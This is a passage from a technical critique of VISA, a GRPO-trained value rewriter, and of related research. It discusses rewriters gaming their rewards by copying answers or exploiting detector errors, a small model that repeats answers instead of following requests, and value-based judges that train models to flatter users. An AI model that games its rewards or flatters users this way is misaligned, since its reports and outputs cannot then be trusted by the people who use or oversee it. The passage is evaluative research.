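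### What cosine similarity ignores

Cosine similarity compares proportions, so (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) get the same score. Suppose the company wants the answer about the knee to express self-direction and security mildly, at 0.5 each. "It's his decision, though bleeding is a real risk" might be rated (0.5, 0.5), and "Only he can decide, and a mistake could kill him" might be rated (1, 1). Both would get the full 2 points, although 0.5 and 1.0 mean different degrees of emphasis in the rewriter's prompt.

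Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage because it makes the reward robust to variations in magnitude. But they also test the rewriter by measuring the distance between its values and the target, which is 0.71 for the second answer. SFT may teach the rewriter something about degree, since the training examples include both levels, but the value reward does nothing to preserve it.

The value reward also can't distinguish between rewrites when the target is neutral. If a hospital wanted an answer that promoted no values, the target would be ten zeros. VISA's algorithm adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the similarity would be 0 for every rewrite, and a neutral answer would earn the same value reward of 1 as a moralizing one.

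The score is also unstable for answers that are almost neutral. Suppose a rewrite scores 0.05 on security and 0 on everything else, which matches the target's direction exactly. If the detector then wrongly adds 0.05 for conformity, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.71. The same error would barely change the similarity if the answer scored 1 on security.

A reward that decreased with distance from the target would fix all of these problems. It would also depend more heavily on how accurately the detector measures degree, so the detector would need to distinguish 0.5 from 1 reliably.

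### Training and testing on the same scores

GRPO reinforces the rewrites that score highest, and some of those scores are high because of detector errors. If eight rewrites are equally good and the detector's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the top score will be about 0.14 too high on average. Systematic errors are worse. If the detector scored rewrites higher for containing the word "safely", the rewriter could learn to add it everywhere, and a test that used the same detector would show this as an improvement.

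Chen and colleagues say they extracted a value vector from each rewrite in their tests, but they don't say which model scored the values. They measured consistency with "an NLI model" (NLI, or natural language inference, is another name for textual entailment), which they also don't name. The appendix has a single prompt for judging consistency, which suggests that they used the same model in training and testing. Their comparison of training methods instead describes consistency as the similarity between two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

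If the tests did reuse the reward models, they favoured VISA's rewriter over GPT-4o and the other prompted models, which weren't trained to raise those scores. The paper's human evaluation is a more independent check.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *V-RoLoRA* and discuss it openly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, first with SFT and then with GRPO, to argue about issues such as school uniforms in line with chosen values. The target is a list with a one or a zero for each value, and it controls how the model mixes several LoRA adapters. A separate discriminator with 0.6 billion parameters predicts which values an answer expresses, and the main reward is the share of its predictions that match the target.

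The researchers used the same discriminator for testing. Their main measure is the F1 score, which is high when the model expresses most of the requested values and few others. Micro-F1 pools all the values, so common ones affect the score most. Macro-F1 gives each value equal weight.

| Model and target | Micro-F1, SFT only | Micro-F1, with GRPO | Macro-F1, SFT only | Macro-F1, with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
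| Qwen, ten Schwartz values | 0.503 | 0.548 | 0.434 | 0.445 |
| Qwen, six moral principles | 0.423 | 0.445 | 0.403 | 0.370 |
| Llama, ten Schwartz values | 0.504 | 0.529 | 0.439 | 0.334 |
| Llama, six moral principles | 0.419 | 0.481 | 0.399 | 0.352 |

GRPO raised micro-F1 in all four cases but lowered macro-F1 in three, so the model got better at common values and worse at rare ones. According to the abstract, the results were the best overall on both measures, but in each case at least one rival method had a higher macro-F1.

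Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to their discriminator, whose training data contained few rare combinations of values. Its micro-F1 was only 72% on Schwartz's values and 78% on the moral principles. Their reward formula may also contribute. Most targets contain two or three of the ten values, so an answer in which the discriminator detects no values still matches seven or eight of the ten labels and gets a reward of 0.7 or 0.8. VISA's cosine reward is better here because such an answer would get only half the maximum.

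Because the discriminator might be biased, the researchers also asked three annotators to compare pairs of answers. V-RoLoRA won 65% of comparisons and lost 27% against a plain LoRA model with the values in its prompt. It won 38% and lost 30% against a baseline whose scores are identical to those of V-RoLoRA without GRPO. This second lead could easily be chance if there were 200 comparisons per baseline, as the main text reports. Chance is less likely if there were 400, as the appendix implies. The annotators may barely have noticed the improvement that the discriminator measured.

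### Normalising each reward separately

Because VISA adds its rewards before GRPO normalises them, each rewrite's advantage is the sum of two parts divided by the same standard deviation, that of the total reward:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_{\text{val},i} - \bar R_{\text{val}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}} + \frac{R_{\text{cons},i} - \bar R_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

The reward that varies more within the group therefore has more influence, even though the formula weights both equally. The next table shows an extreme case with four invented rewrites.

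| Rewrite | Value reward | Consistency reward | Advantage, rewards summed first | Advantage, rewards normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0 |
| B | 1.92 | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0 |
| C | 1.94 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0 |
| D | 1.96 | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0 |

When the rewards are summed first, consistency determines the ranking. That seems right here, since a gain of 0.06 on values isn't worth losing most of the content. But if consistency varied by hundredths and the value reward by tenths, the value reward would determine it instead. Chen and colleagues don't report how much each reward varied among the eight rewrites of an answer, so readers can't tell which one influenced VISA's training more.

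The last column uses the main step of a method that *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) proposes for training with several rewards. The method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the totals across the whole training batch.

Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned about lost information. Suppose two answers face two pass-or-fail tests, and the first answer fails both. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second passes one test or both. Normalising each test's reward separately doubles these to −1.41 and +1.41 when the second passes both. VISA's rewards are continuous, so exact ties are less likely, but GRPO still discards the overall size of the differences.

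In their first experiment, the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. When the researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. This may be because the correctness reward spanned six points and the format reward only one. Without the division, groups that differed only in format would have produced much smaller updates.

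They then trained three models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Too long before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
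| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate, and GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, so the paper's claim that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO is slightly overstated.

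It's less clear that GDPO would help VISA. In the example with four rewrites, separate normalisation gives a difference of 0.06 in the value reward the same weight as a difference of 0.6 in consistency. The two cancel, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the value differences were only noise from the detector, that noise would have cancelled a real signal of lost content. Liu and colleagues computed their rewards with exact checks, such as counting tokens, which have no such noise.

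Other researchers have used GDPO for different tasks. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information. *APE* (2026), which improves prompts for image generators, uses it when another model supplies several scores. APE's setup is closer to VISA's, but comparing GRPO and GDPO on VISA's own rewards would be even more informative.

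### Making one reward depend on the other

Normalisation doesn't stop a model from optimising whichever reward is easier. In the mathematics experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full reward for length within about 100 steps under either method, while its accuracy fell. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed little, and overlong answers clearly increased only at 0.25.

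Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, the larger model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its score before training. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

In VISA, copying is an easy way to earn the consistency reward. If that reward counted only when the cosine similarity reached 0.9, the copy's total in the earlier example would fall from 2.82 to 1.82, while the full edit would still earn 2.80 and the light edit 2.91.

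A hospital might prefer the opposite condition, with no value reward unless consistency reached 0.8. This would stop the rewriter from dropping a warning to raise its value score, but a copy would still earn 2.82. Imposing both conditions would fix both faults, but few early rewrites would meet either one, and most of the benefit of partial credit would be lost.

### Questions and embeddings

A developer can't tell from a consistency score of 0.8 what went wrong. The rewrite might have lost a warning, or the entailment model might have scored a harmless paraphrase incorrectly. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, Rrv and colleagues, 2025) makes rewards easier to inspect by splitting them into separate evaluations, written as structured programs in ordinary language, for principles such as honesty and harmlessness. During GRPO training, the model drafts an answer, critiques it and revises it, and the evaluations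 cover both the draft and the revision.

The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had its safety training removed. Their method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 68.7%, while the model wrongly refused only 0.67% of harmless requests. They report that it outperformed DPO, as well as GRPO with leading reward models, after the same amount of training.

For the answer about the father's knee, one question might be "Does the rewrite still recommend extra blood tests?" A "no" would identify the fault. But a list of questions written for medical answers could easily omit the one detail that matters in a particular case, whereas an entailment model compares the whole text.

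Embeddings offer a simpler way to reward meaning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them to train a model on Tibetan, a language with little training data. They blame the alignment tax partly on SFT, which makes a model imitate the exact words of its examples. Their GRPO reward compares the meaning of the model's output with that of a reference, so a good translation can score highly with different wording. They report that this preserved the model's general abilities better than SFT did.

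The model began with SFT on 5,000 pairs of Tibetan and Chinese sentences, then trained on about 90,000 more examples with the semantic reward. Su and colleagues found that semantic similarity on the translation test rose from 0.56 to 0.72, but some rise was likely because this measure is close to the reward. BLEU-4, which counts short runs of words shared with a reference translation, also rose, from 0.40 to 0.45. This is better evidence of real improvement because the reward wasn't based on exact wording. The baseline is the model after its first 5,000 pairs, though, so the extra data could account for part of the gain.

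Embedding similarity would probably be a poor replacement for VISA's entailment score. "He can take ibuprofen" and "he can't take ibuprofen" share almost all their words, so an embedding model may place them close together. Testing entailment in both directions is also meant to show whether a rewrite added a claim or left one out, which a single similarity score can't do.

### Values that encourage flattery

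A reward can measure the intended value accurately and still teach something else along with it. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding particular values makes a model sycophantic. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction or resistance. Arora and colleagues did not run this kind of test in their study.

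The researchers started with 3,602 values and picked 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one version of the judge's instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each version and tested it on about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement.

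Models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite versions and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The emphasising version had the higher rate for all 20 values. The gap was largest for supportiveness (6.0 percentage points), narrative integrity (4.7), social harmony (4.0), and responsiveness and user compliance (both 3.7). The average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further.

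Some of the judge's instructions encouraged sycophancy almost explicitly. Those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A model that learned to flatter from them was doing what the judge rewarded, so the fault lay in how Claude had defined the value. When the researchers tried 20 random values, the gaps were positive for some and negative for others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as evidence that the mechanism exists, and caution against using it to estimate how common the problem is in deployed systems.

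VISA has some protection against this. Its training data comes from Community Alignment, where the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 15.8% of pairs and less agreeable in 14.3%. The difference was much larger in HH-RLHF, at 35.5% to 24.9%. The consistency reward should also discourage a rewriter from removing a correction in the original answer.

But that protection fails when a change raises one reward by more than it lowers the other. Suppose the father insists that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, the original answer corrects him, and the user has asked for much more benevolence. If softening the correction raised the cosine similarity by 0.3 and lowered consistency by 0.2, the softer answer would receive a higher total reward.

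## Does the rewriter hit the target values and keep the meaning?

VISA's trained rewriter keeps far more of the original meaning than the same model did before training, but it matches the target values only slightly better. Both findings rest on automated scores. The meaning score probably comes from a small entailment model that misses many errors. From the paper's description, the human tests didn't cover whether the rewrites kept the facts.

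### Against GPT-4o and Gemini

Chen and colleagues compared the trained Qwen3-4B with its untrained version and three commercial models, each under three prompts. The simple prompt is a short instruction to match the target values while strictly keeping the key meaning. The rules prompt is the long system prompt written for VISA's rewriter, and the reasoning prompt adds a request to think first.

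| Model and prompt | Consistency | Value similarity | Value distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, simple | 0.841 | 0.694 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rules | 0.765 | 0.698 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning | 0.681 | 0.699 | 0.808 |
| GPT-4o, simple | 0.783 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o, rules | 0.679 | 0.721 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 0.651 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, simple | 0.613 | 0.746 | 0.710 |
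| Gemini-3-Pro, rules | 0.493 | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning | 0.583 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.234 | 0.674 | 0.908 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with VISA | 0.873 | 0.708 | 0.776 |

Training raised consistency by 0.64 but cosine similarity to the target values by only 0.03. Chen and colleagues call the 0.03 gain "substantial", yet they describe Gemini's slightly larger lead over their own model as marginal.

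A similarity of 0.71 is not very close. A rewrite would score 0.71 if a user asked for self-direction and security equally and it expressed only one of them. The scores also vary a lot between answers, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Chen and colleagues don't give the size of the test set, but with 500 answers, the margin of error on the 0.03 gain would be about ±0.04, or less if both versions rewrote the same answers. The fall in value distance, from 0.908 to 0.776, is stronger evidence that training improved the match.

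The averages don't show whether the rewriter distinguishes a mild emphasis from a strong one. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests models on this by requesting a value at a given intensity and then ranking the results. A similar test of VISA would be useful because its value reward ignores intensity.

The longer prompts lowered consistency for every commercial model. They moved GPT-4o closer to the target values, but GPT-4o-mini hardly at all. This may be because the simple prompt focuses on keeping the meaning and has little about values, so a light edit is enough. The longer prompts require the model to explain why the facts matter in terms of the target values, which encourages additions.

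For a developer, the most relevant comparison is probably GPT-4o-mini with the simple prompt. Without any training, it came within 0.03 of VISA on consistency and 0.014 on value similarity. VISA's consistency scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.11 compared with 0.15. A hospital could also run a 4-billion-parameter rewriter on its own computers, without sending patients' questions to another company. But all three commercial models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, which might well outperform both VISA and GPT-4o-mini.

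### How would an unchanged copy score?

The paper leaves out the most obvious baseline for a rewriter, an unchanged copy of the original answer, even though copying can earn more reward than editing. The averages in the table give VISA's rewriter a reward of about 2.58 out of 3 (1.708 for values and 0.873 for consistency). A copy should have a consistency close to 1, so copying every answer would have earned more if the originals' average similarity to their targets was above about 0.58. Even the untrained model, which lost most of the content, had a similarity of 0.67.

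The value distances are more encouraging. In VISA's training data, the two answers in a pair differ on about five of the ten values, by at least 0.5 each. If the test pairs are similar, an unchanged copy of the input answer would be about $\sqrt{5 \times 0.5^2}$, or 1.1, from its target. The trained Qwen3-4B's rewrites were 0.776 from their targets on average, so the model probably did more than copy.

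### Four ways to train a rewriter

Chen and colleagues also trained four models with SFT, DPO, SimPO and GRPO. They counted a rewrite as a "joint success" if its value distance was below 0.8 and its consistency was above 0.3.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SimPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Consistency | 0.419 | 0.176 | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.820 |
| | Value distance | 0.816 | 0.876 | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.742 |
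| | Joint success | 36.7% | 8.2% | 34.0% | 35.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Consistency | 0.512 | 0.215 | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.760 |
| | Value distance | 0.898 | 0.857 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.821 |
| | Joint success | 29.2% | 12.3% | 29.8% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Consistency | 0.448 | 0.186 | 0.446 | 0.437 | 0.877 |
| | Value distance | 1.064 | 0.920 | 1.053 | 1.059 | 1.008 |
| | Joint success | 9.7% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
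| Qwen3-0.6B | Consistency | 0.783 | 0.281 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.848 |
| | Value distance | 1.077 | 0.915 | 1.078 | 1.077 | 1.082 |
| | Joint success | 16.1% | 13.7% | 15.3% | 15.7% | 16.3% |

The consistency threshold is very lenient. The combined score gives the forward direction twice the weight of the backward one, so a rewrite that scores 0 forward and 0.95 backward gets 0.32 and passes.

The value threshold is harder to judge. The paper calls its distance "quantized", which presumably means that it rounds value scores to the nearest 0.5. If so, a rewrite can pass when it is one step off on two values (a distance of 0.71) but not on three (0.87). That is fairly demanding across ten values, but when the user asks for a small change, an unchanged answer can pass. For example, if a hospital wanted self-direction raised by one step and the rewriter returned the answer unchanged, the distance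 would be 0.5, which counts as a success.

GRPO nearly doubled the joint success rate of the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, to 65%, but most of that gain came from consistency. The GRPO rewrites had an average consistency score of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so almost all of them must have cleared the 0.3 threshold, and the 65% is essentially the share that came close enough to the target values. For the untrained model, the average and spread suggest that roughly 72% of rewrites cleared the consistency threshold. If the two conditions were independent, about half of its rewrites came close enough to the target values. On that rough estimate, GRPO raised this share from about 50% to 65%.

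SFT greatly reduced consistency, which is unsurprising because its training pairs were separate answers to the same question, not real rewrites. DPO and SimPO barely changed anything. Chen and colleagues correctly write that these two methods improve on SFT, but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher joint success rate without further training than with any of the three methods.

These results don't show that GRPO is a better algorithm than DPO for the task. GRPO was trained on a value score and a consistency score that were also used in the tests, while DPO and SimPO were apparently trained without either. The paper also lists training settings only for SFT and GRPO, so the settings for DPO and SimPO may have been poor. A fairer comparison would sample eight rewrites of each answer, score them with VISA's reward, and train DPO on the best and worst as a preference pair.

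SFT came closer to the target values than GRPO on the two smallest models, although Chen and colleagues also claim in the main text that GRPO achieved the lowest value distance. They acknowledge the exception for Qwen3-0.6B in the appendix. GRPO raised that model's consistency but left its value distance almost unchanged. The average error on each of the ten values moved by less than 0.01, and the total distance is about what one would expect if the model had copied the answer. Chen and colleagues say that GRPO "conservatively protects semantics" in small models, but a simpler description is that the model learned to repeat the answer and ignore the request.

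### Conflicting scores for one model

Qwen3-4B appears in both comparisons, with quite different results. GRPO raised its consistency by 0.64 in the first (from 0.234 to 0.873) and by 0.25 in the second (from 0.512 to 0.760). The paper doesn't explain the difference. The test questions, prompts or training runs may have differed, but the formula isn't the cause, because both experiments combine the forward and backward scores in the same way.

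The difference matters because a consistency of 0.760 would put VISA's rewriter behind both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o with the simple prompt. VISA's lead in the first comparison is uncertain until someone runs all the models on the same answers with the same settings. The main text also highlights a large lead for GRPO on Qwen3-8B, but the detailed results don't include that model.

The inconsistent definitions of "forward" and "backward" also make these results hard to interpret. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.768 forward and 0.923 backward, which means its main fault was adding unsupported claims by the main text's definition, but leaving things out by the appendix's. The first seems more likely, since the rewriter's instructions ask it to supply new reasons for the facts. A hospital would want to know which it was, because invented claims and missing warnings call for different checks.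 Either way, a score of 0.768 is too low to justify the paper's description of the information flow as "bijective and lossless".

### What the human evaluators checked

VISA's rewriter had the highest win rate in the human comparisons (57.0%, n = 668), ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. If the 668 judgements were independent and had no ties, the margin of error is about ±4 points, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

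It's unclear, though, whether the evaluators preferred VISA's rewrites for their values, their faithfulness or their style, because neither of the two evaluation tasks the paper describes involves choosing between rewrites. In one, evaluators compared two analyses of the values in an answer, which tests the training labels. In the other, they named the one to three most prominent values in a single answer.

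The average match score on the second task was 7.60 out of 10, the highest among the models tested. The score is apparently the number of values on which the evaluators' judgement (promotes, opposes or neutral) agreed with the target, but it is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose that any value an evaluator didn't name counted as neutral. If the target promoted two values, an evaluator who named none would match eight. If it promoted five, an evaluator who correctly named three would also match eight, the highest score possible in that case. The evaluators should also have judged some rewrites against randomly chosen targets, to show how high the score gets by chance.

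Chen and colleagues illustrate VISA's advantage with an answer about prioritising tasks. The target emphasised self-direction, achievement, security, conformity and benevolence. VISA's rewrite kept the advice and scored 0.88 for value similarity and 0.87 for consistency. GPT-4o added collective well-being and sustainable practices, and its rewrite scored 0.03 for consistency. But GPT-4o's consistency averaged between 0.65 and 0.78 across the three prompts, so the example is one of its worst failures and weak evidence of its usual performance. VISA's value similarity score is also well above its average of 0.71.

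Nobody outside the group seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique of VISA as of October 2026.

### How accurate are entailment scores?

Chen and colleagues don't name their entailment model, but the prompt in their appendix closely matches the template for Vectara's hallucination evaluation model, HHEM-2.1-Open, so they probably used that. This free model has 110 million parameters, less than 3% as many as the rewriter it would have been used to supervise.

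Its score isn't the share of content a rewrite kept. In one of Vectara's examples, the hypothesis "I am in United States" scores only 0.65 against the premise "I am in California", though nothing is missing or wrong. Swapping the two sentences lowers the score to 0.13.

HHEM also misses many errors. In Vectara's own tests on a collection called RAGTruth, it caught 32% of the unfaithful summaries and 54% of the unfaithful answers to questions. When it flagged a text, it was right 76% of the time for summaries and 67% for answers. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful texts and on unfaithful ones, was still slightly higher than that of a 2023 version of GPT-4. HHEM's training data included other examples from RAGTruth, so it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

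*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM on four collections of summaries. Several of its authors work for Vectara. HHEM's balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with the best prompt tested. On FaithBench, a collection of hard cases, HHEM scored only 52.6%. FaithBench's creators had chosen articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed, which probably lowered HHEM's score.

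Their own method did much better. When they showed the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, nine other summaries of the same article with people's notes on the errors in each, it reached 84.0% on FaithBench. The same approach could work for VISA if people first annotated several rewrites of each test answer.

Results from other kinds of text are mixed. For summaries of clinical trials, *Faithful by Design* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between entailment scores and people's ratings of faithfulness. With 51 summaries, the true figure could lie between about 0.03 and 0.53. The scores were worst at tracking unsupported claims, which seem to be the fault a value rewriter is most likely to introduce. For short descriptions of hotels, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found a moderate correlation between entailment scores and human judgements. The scores were among the best ready-made measures,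 while language models were unreliable judges. The finding about language models conflicts with Tamber and colleagues' results, so the best judge probably depends on the task.

Random scoring errors would matter little for VISA's largest differences. A less accurate scorer than HHEM could still rank GRPO's rewrites, which scored 0.82, above SFT's, which scored 0.18. The lead over GPT-4o-mini is only 0.03, so a different scorer could reverse it. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025), entailment scores and scores from a language model were both poor for the systems tested but ranked them differently.

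GRPO can also learn to exploit the scorer's systematic errors, as it can the value detector's. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) raised the scores of several automatic measures by adding empty phrases to summaries. For most of the measures, adding a random sentence from the source to a summary with an error often raised the score as much as correcting the error. They didn't test HHEM. If it shares this weakness, a rewrite with one dangerous change could still score well by copying everything around it.

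Entailment models also penalise harmless changes of wording. Ramprasad and Wallace found that two of the measures often gave lower scores when a sentence expressed the same fact with a negation. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) also reports that an entailment check couldn't distinguish a harmless negation from one that reversed the meaning. A value rewriter may often need to turn "ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen" into "don't take ibuprofen without asking your doctor", or the reverse.

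Missing context also causes errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998", where "it" is a programming language named in the previous sentence. An entailment model that saw only this sentence judged that the sentence didn't support a claim naming the language. Similarly, VISA's consistency prompt includes the two answers but not the user's question. If the original begins "No, it could cause a serious bleed" and the rewrite begins "Ibuprofen could cause a serious bleed", the scorer may wrongly judge that their meanings differ.

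### When the facts survive but the advice changes

Even a perfect entailment model would miss some ways a rewrite can mislead. Entailment doesn't depend on which claim comes first, how much space a warning takes up or how worried the writer sounds, and these are the things VISA's rewriter is supposed to change.

The rewriter's prompt uses the example of an answer recommending "Stock A". The rewriter must keep the recommendation, but it may call the purchase a "smart ambition" to express achievement or a "calculated move" to express security. The facts and the advice stay the same, but the new wording might persuade a cautious reader to buy a stock that the original wording would have put them off buying. "Calculated" also implies that someone has assessed the risk. An entailment model might detect this added claim, but one adjective is unlikely to lower a long answer's score by much.

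The same could happen with the answer about the father's knee. The original might first warn that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, and then recommend paracetamol. A rewrite with more self-direction might open by saying that he knows his own body best, recommend paracetamol as the usual choice, and mention only in its last sentence that ibuprofen carries a higher risk of serious bleeding. The rewrite contains both facts, but he is more likely to take ibuprofen after reading it than after reading the original.

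Entailment scores can also penalise the change that the user wanted. "He should do as his doctor says" and "it's his decision, with his doctor's advice" do not entail each other, so changing the first, bossy answer into the second should lower the consistency score somewhat, even though the rewrite is good. A rewriter that always scored close to 1 would not be changing such sentences.

A direct test would give some readers the original answer and others the rewrite, then ask both groups what they would do. The company might want its chatbot to sound less bossy. But if 20% of readers would give the father ibuprofen after reading the rewrite, compared with 5% after reading the original, the rewrite would have failed, regardless of its consistency score.

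## How can a model learn a task and keep its values?

A model can probably learn a new task with less change to its values than ordinary SFT causes, but there is little direct evidence. VISA's rewriter doesn't help, because it edits a model's output without changing the model. A company that wants its chatbot to learn pharmacology has to train the chatbot. The company can change the training examples, restrict the updates, blend the new parameters with the old, or train as usual and correct the values afterwards with a prompt. Most tests of these methods measured ability or safety, not the values a model expresses.

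### Searching for better training data

Chen and colleagues did measure expressed values, in a second use of VISA that they call adaptive value search. If the worked solutions in a mathematics dataset pull a model's values off course, rewriting the solutions to express other values might cancel the pull. Nobody knows in advance which values would do that, so the method tries many of them. Each round has five steps:

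1. Draw several value vectors at random from a normal distribution.
2. Have the rewriter produce a version of the training data for each vector.
3. Give a copy of the original model a short trial training on each version.
4. Score each trial model by its accuracy plus one minus its value drift.
5. Keep the vectors that scored above the group's average, and use them to update the distribution for the next round.

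For the medical chatbot, an exam answer might read "He must not take ibuprofen." A version with more self-direction might read "Ibuprofen would put him at high risk of a bleed, so paracetamol is the safer choice." The model could learn the same pharmacology from either, but only the first would teach it to give orders. The search changes the answering model, which the rewriter leaves frozen, so the protection of freezing it no longer applies.

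Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and tested them on the mathematics questions in MMLU. They measured drift along their four value dimensions. The last column of the table shows scores calculated from their results with the search's own formula.

| Model | Training | Value drift | Mathematics accuracy | Accuracy + (1 − drift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
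| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 0 | 36.45% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SFT | 0.119 | 38.07% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | VISA search | 0.078 | 38.55% | 1.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0 | 52.24% | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 0.077 | 57.69% | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | VISA search | 0.044 | 57.60% | 1.53 |

The search reduced drift by 35% for the small model and 43% for the large one, with about the same accuracy as SFT. But by the search's own scoring formula, the small model scored best without training, and the large model scored only 0.01 higher with the search than without training.

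The formula arbitrarily treats one percentage point of accuracy as equal in value to 0.01 of drift. The search is worthwhile only if 0.01 of drift matters less than 0.27 points of accuracy for the small model, or 1.2 points for the large one. A hospital would have to decide how much a given amount of drift matters, and the scale offers little guidance.

### Is the drift really lower?

The paper gives no margins of error, but the value test has only 60 questions, so drift can be roughly converted into a number of changed questions. If drift is the average change in win rate across the questions, most of it might come from questions that flip between 0 and 1, because win rates on this test tend towards those values. SFT would then have flipped about seven questions for the small model, and the search between four and five. For the large model, SFT would have flipped about five and the search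 about three.

On that assumption, a drift of 0.119 has a margin of error of about ±0.08, twice the gap between SFT and the search. Comparing the two trained models question by question would narrow the margin, but a difference of two or three questions could still be due to chance. The result would be more reliable if the drift came from small changes on many questions. The search also did better than SFT for both models, which is slight evidence in its favour.

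Even an unchanged model would show some drift if tested twice. In the worst case, where every win rate is near 0.5 and the formula averages the size of the change on each question, 20 answers per question would produce a drift of about 0.13 from chance alone, more than any figure in the table. The real amount is probably much smaller, because most win rates won't be near 0.5. The zeros in the table are presumably there by definition, but testing the untrained model a second time would measure the drift from chance.

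The search has another advantage over SFT because it selects for the same two scores that the table reports. If each trial's combined score had a random error of 0.02, the best of 80 equally good value vectors would look about 0.05 better than it really was. The search's actual lead over SFT on the combined score was 0.05 for the small model and 0.03 for the large one. Chen and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of questions for the final test, which could have shown whether the search found better data or just data that suited these 60 questions.

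The experiment also can't show that the values in the data made the difference. Every training set in the search went through VISA's rewriter, while SFT used the original solutions. If the rewriter was a Qwen model, as in the paper's main experiments, its wording may have been closer to how the two Qwen3 models already wrote. A good control would be to rewrite the solutions once, with a random value vector, and train on the result. Chen and colleagues don't report which vector the search chose, so readers can't tell what values it added to the solutions. They say the result "proves" that the search found a safe direction in the parameter space, but the search was over lists of ten numbers, not directions in that space.

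The paper doesn't give the number of vectors or rounds, so how much work the method takes is unknown, but it could easily be a lot. Eight vectors a round for ten rounds would require 40,000 rewritten solutions, 80 trial models and 96,000 judgements from GPT-4o.

### A search that can't narrow

The update rule in the paper would not work as printed. If $\bar v$ is the average of the successful vectors and $S$ is their spread around the new mean, the rule is

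$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \alpha\,\bar v, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \alpha S + \epsilon I$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the search, $\Sigma$ is its covariance (how widely it samples), $\alpha$ is a step size and $\epsilon I$ is a small constant that keeps the search from collapsing to a point. Each round adds a spread to $\Sigma$, and a spread can't be negative, so the search can only widen, which contradicts the text's description of a search that gradually narrows.

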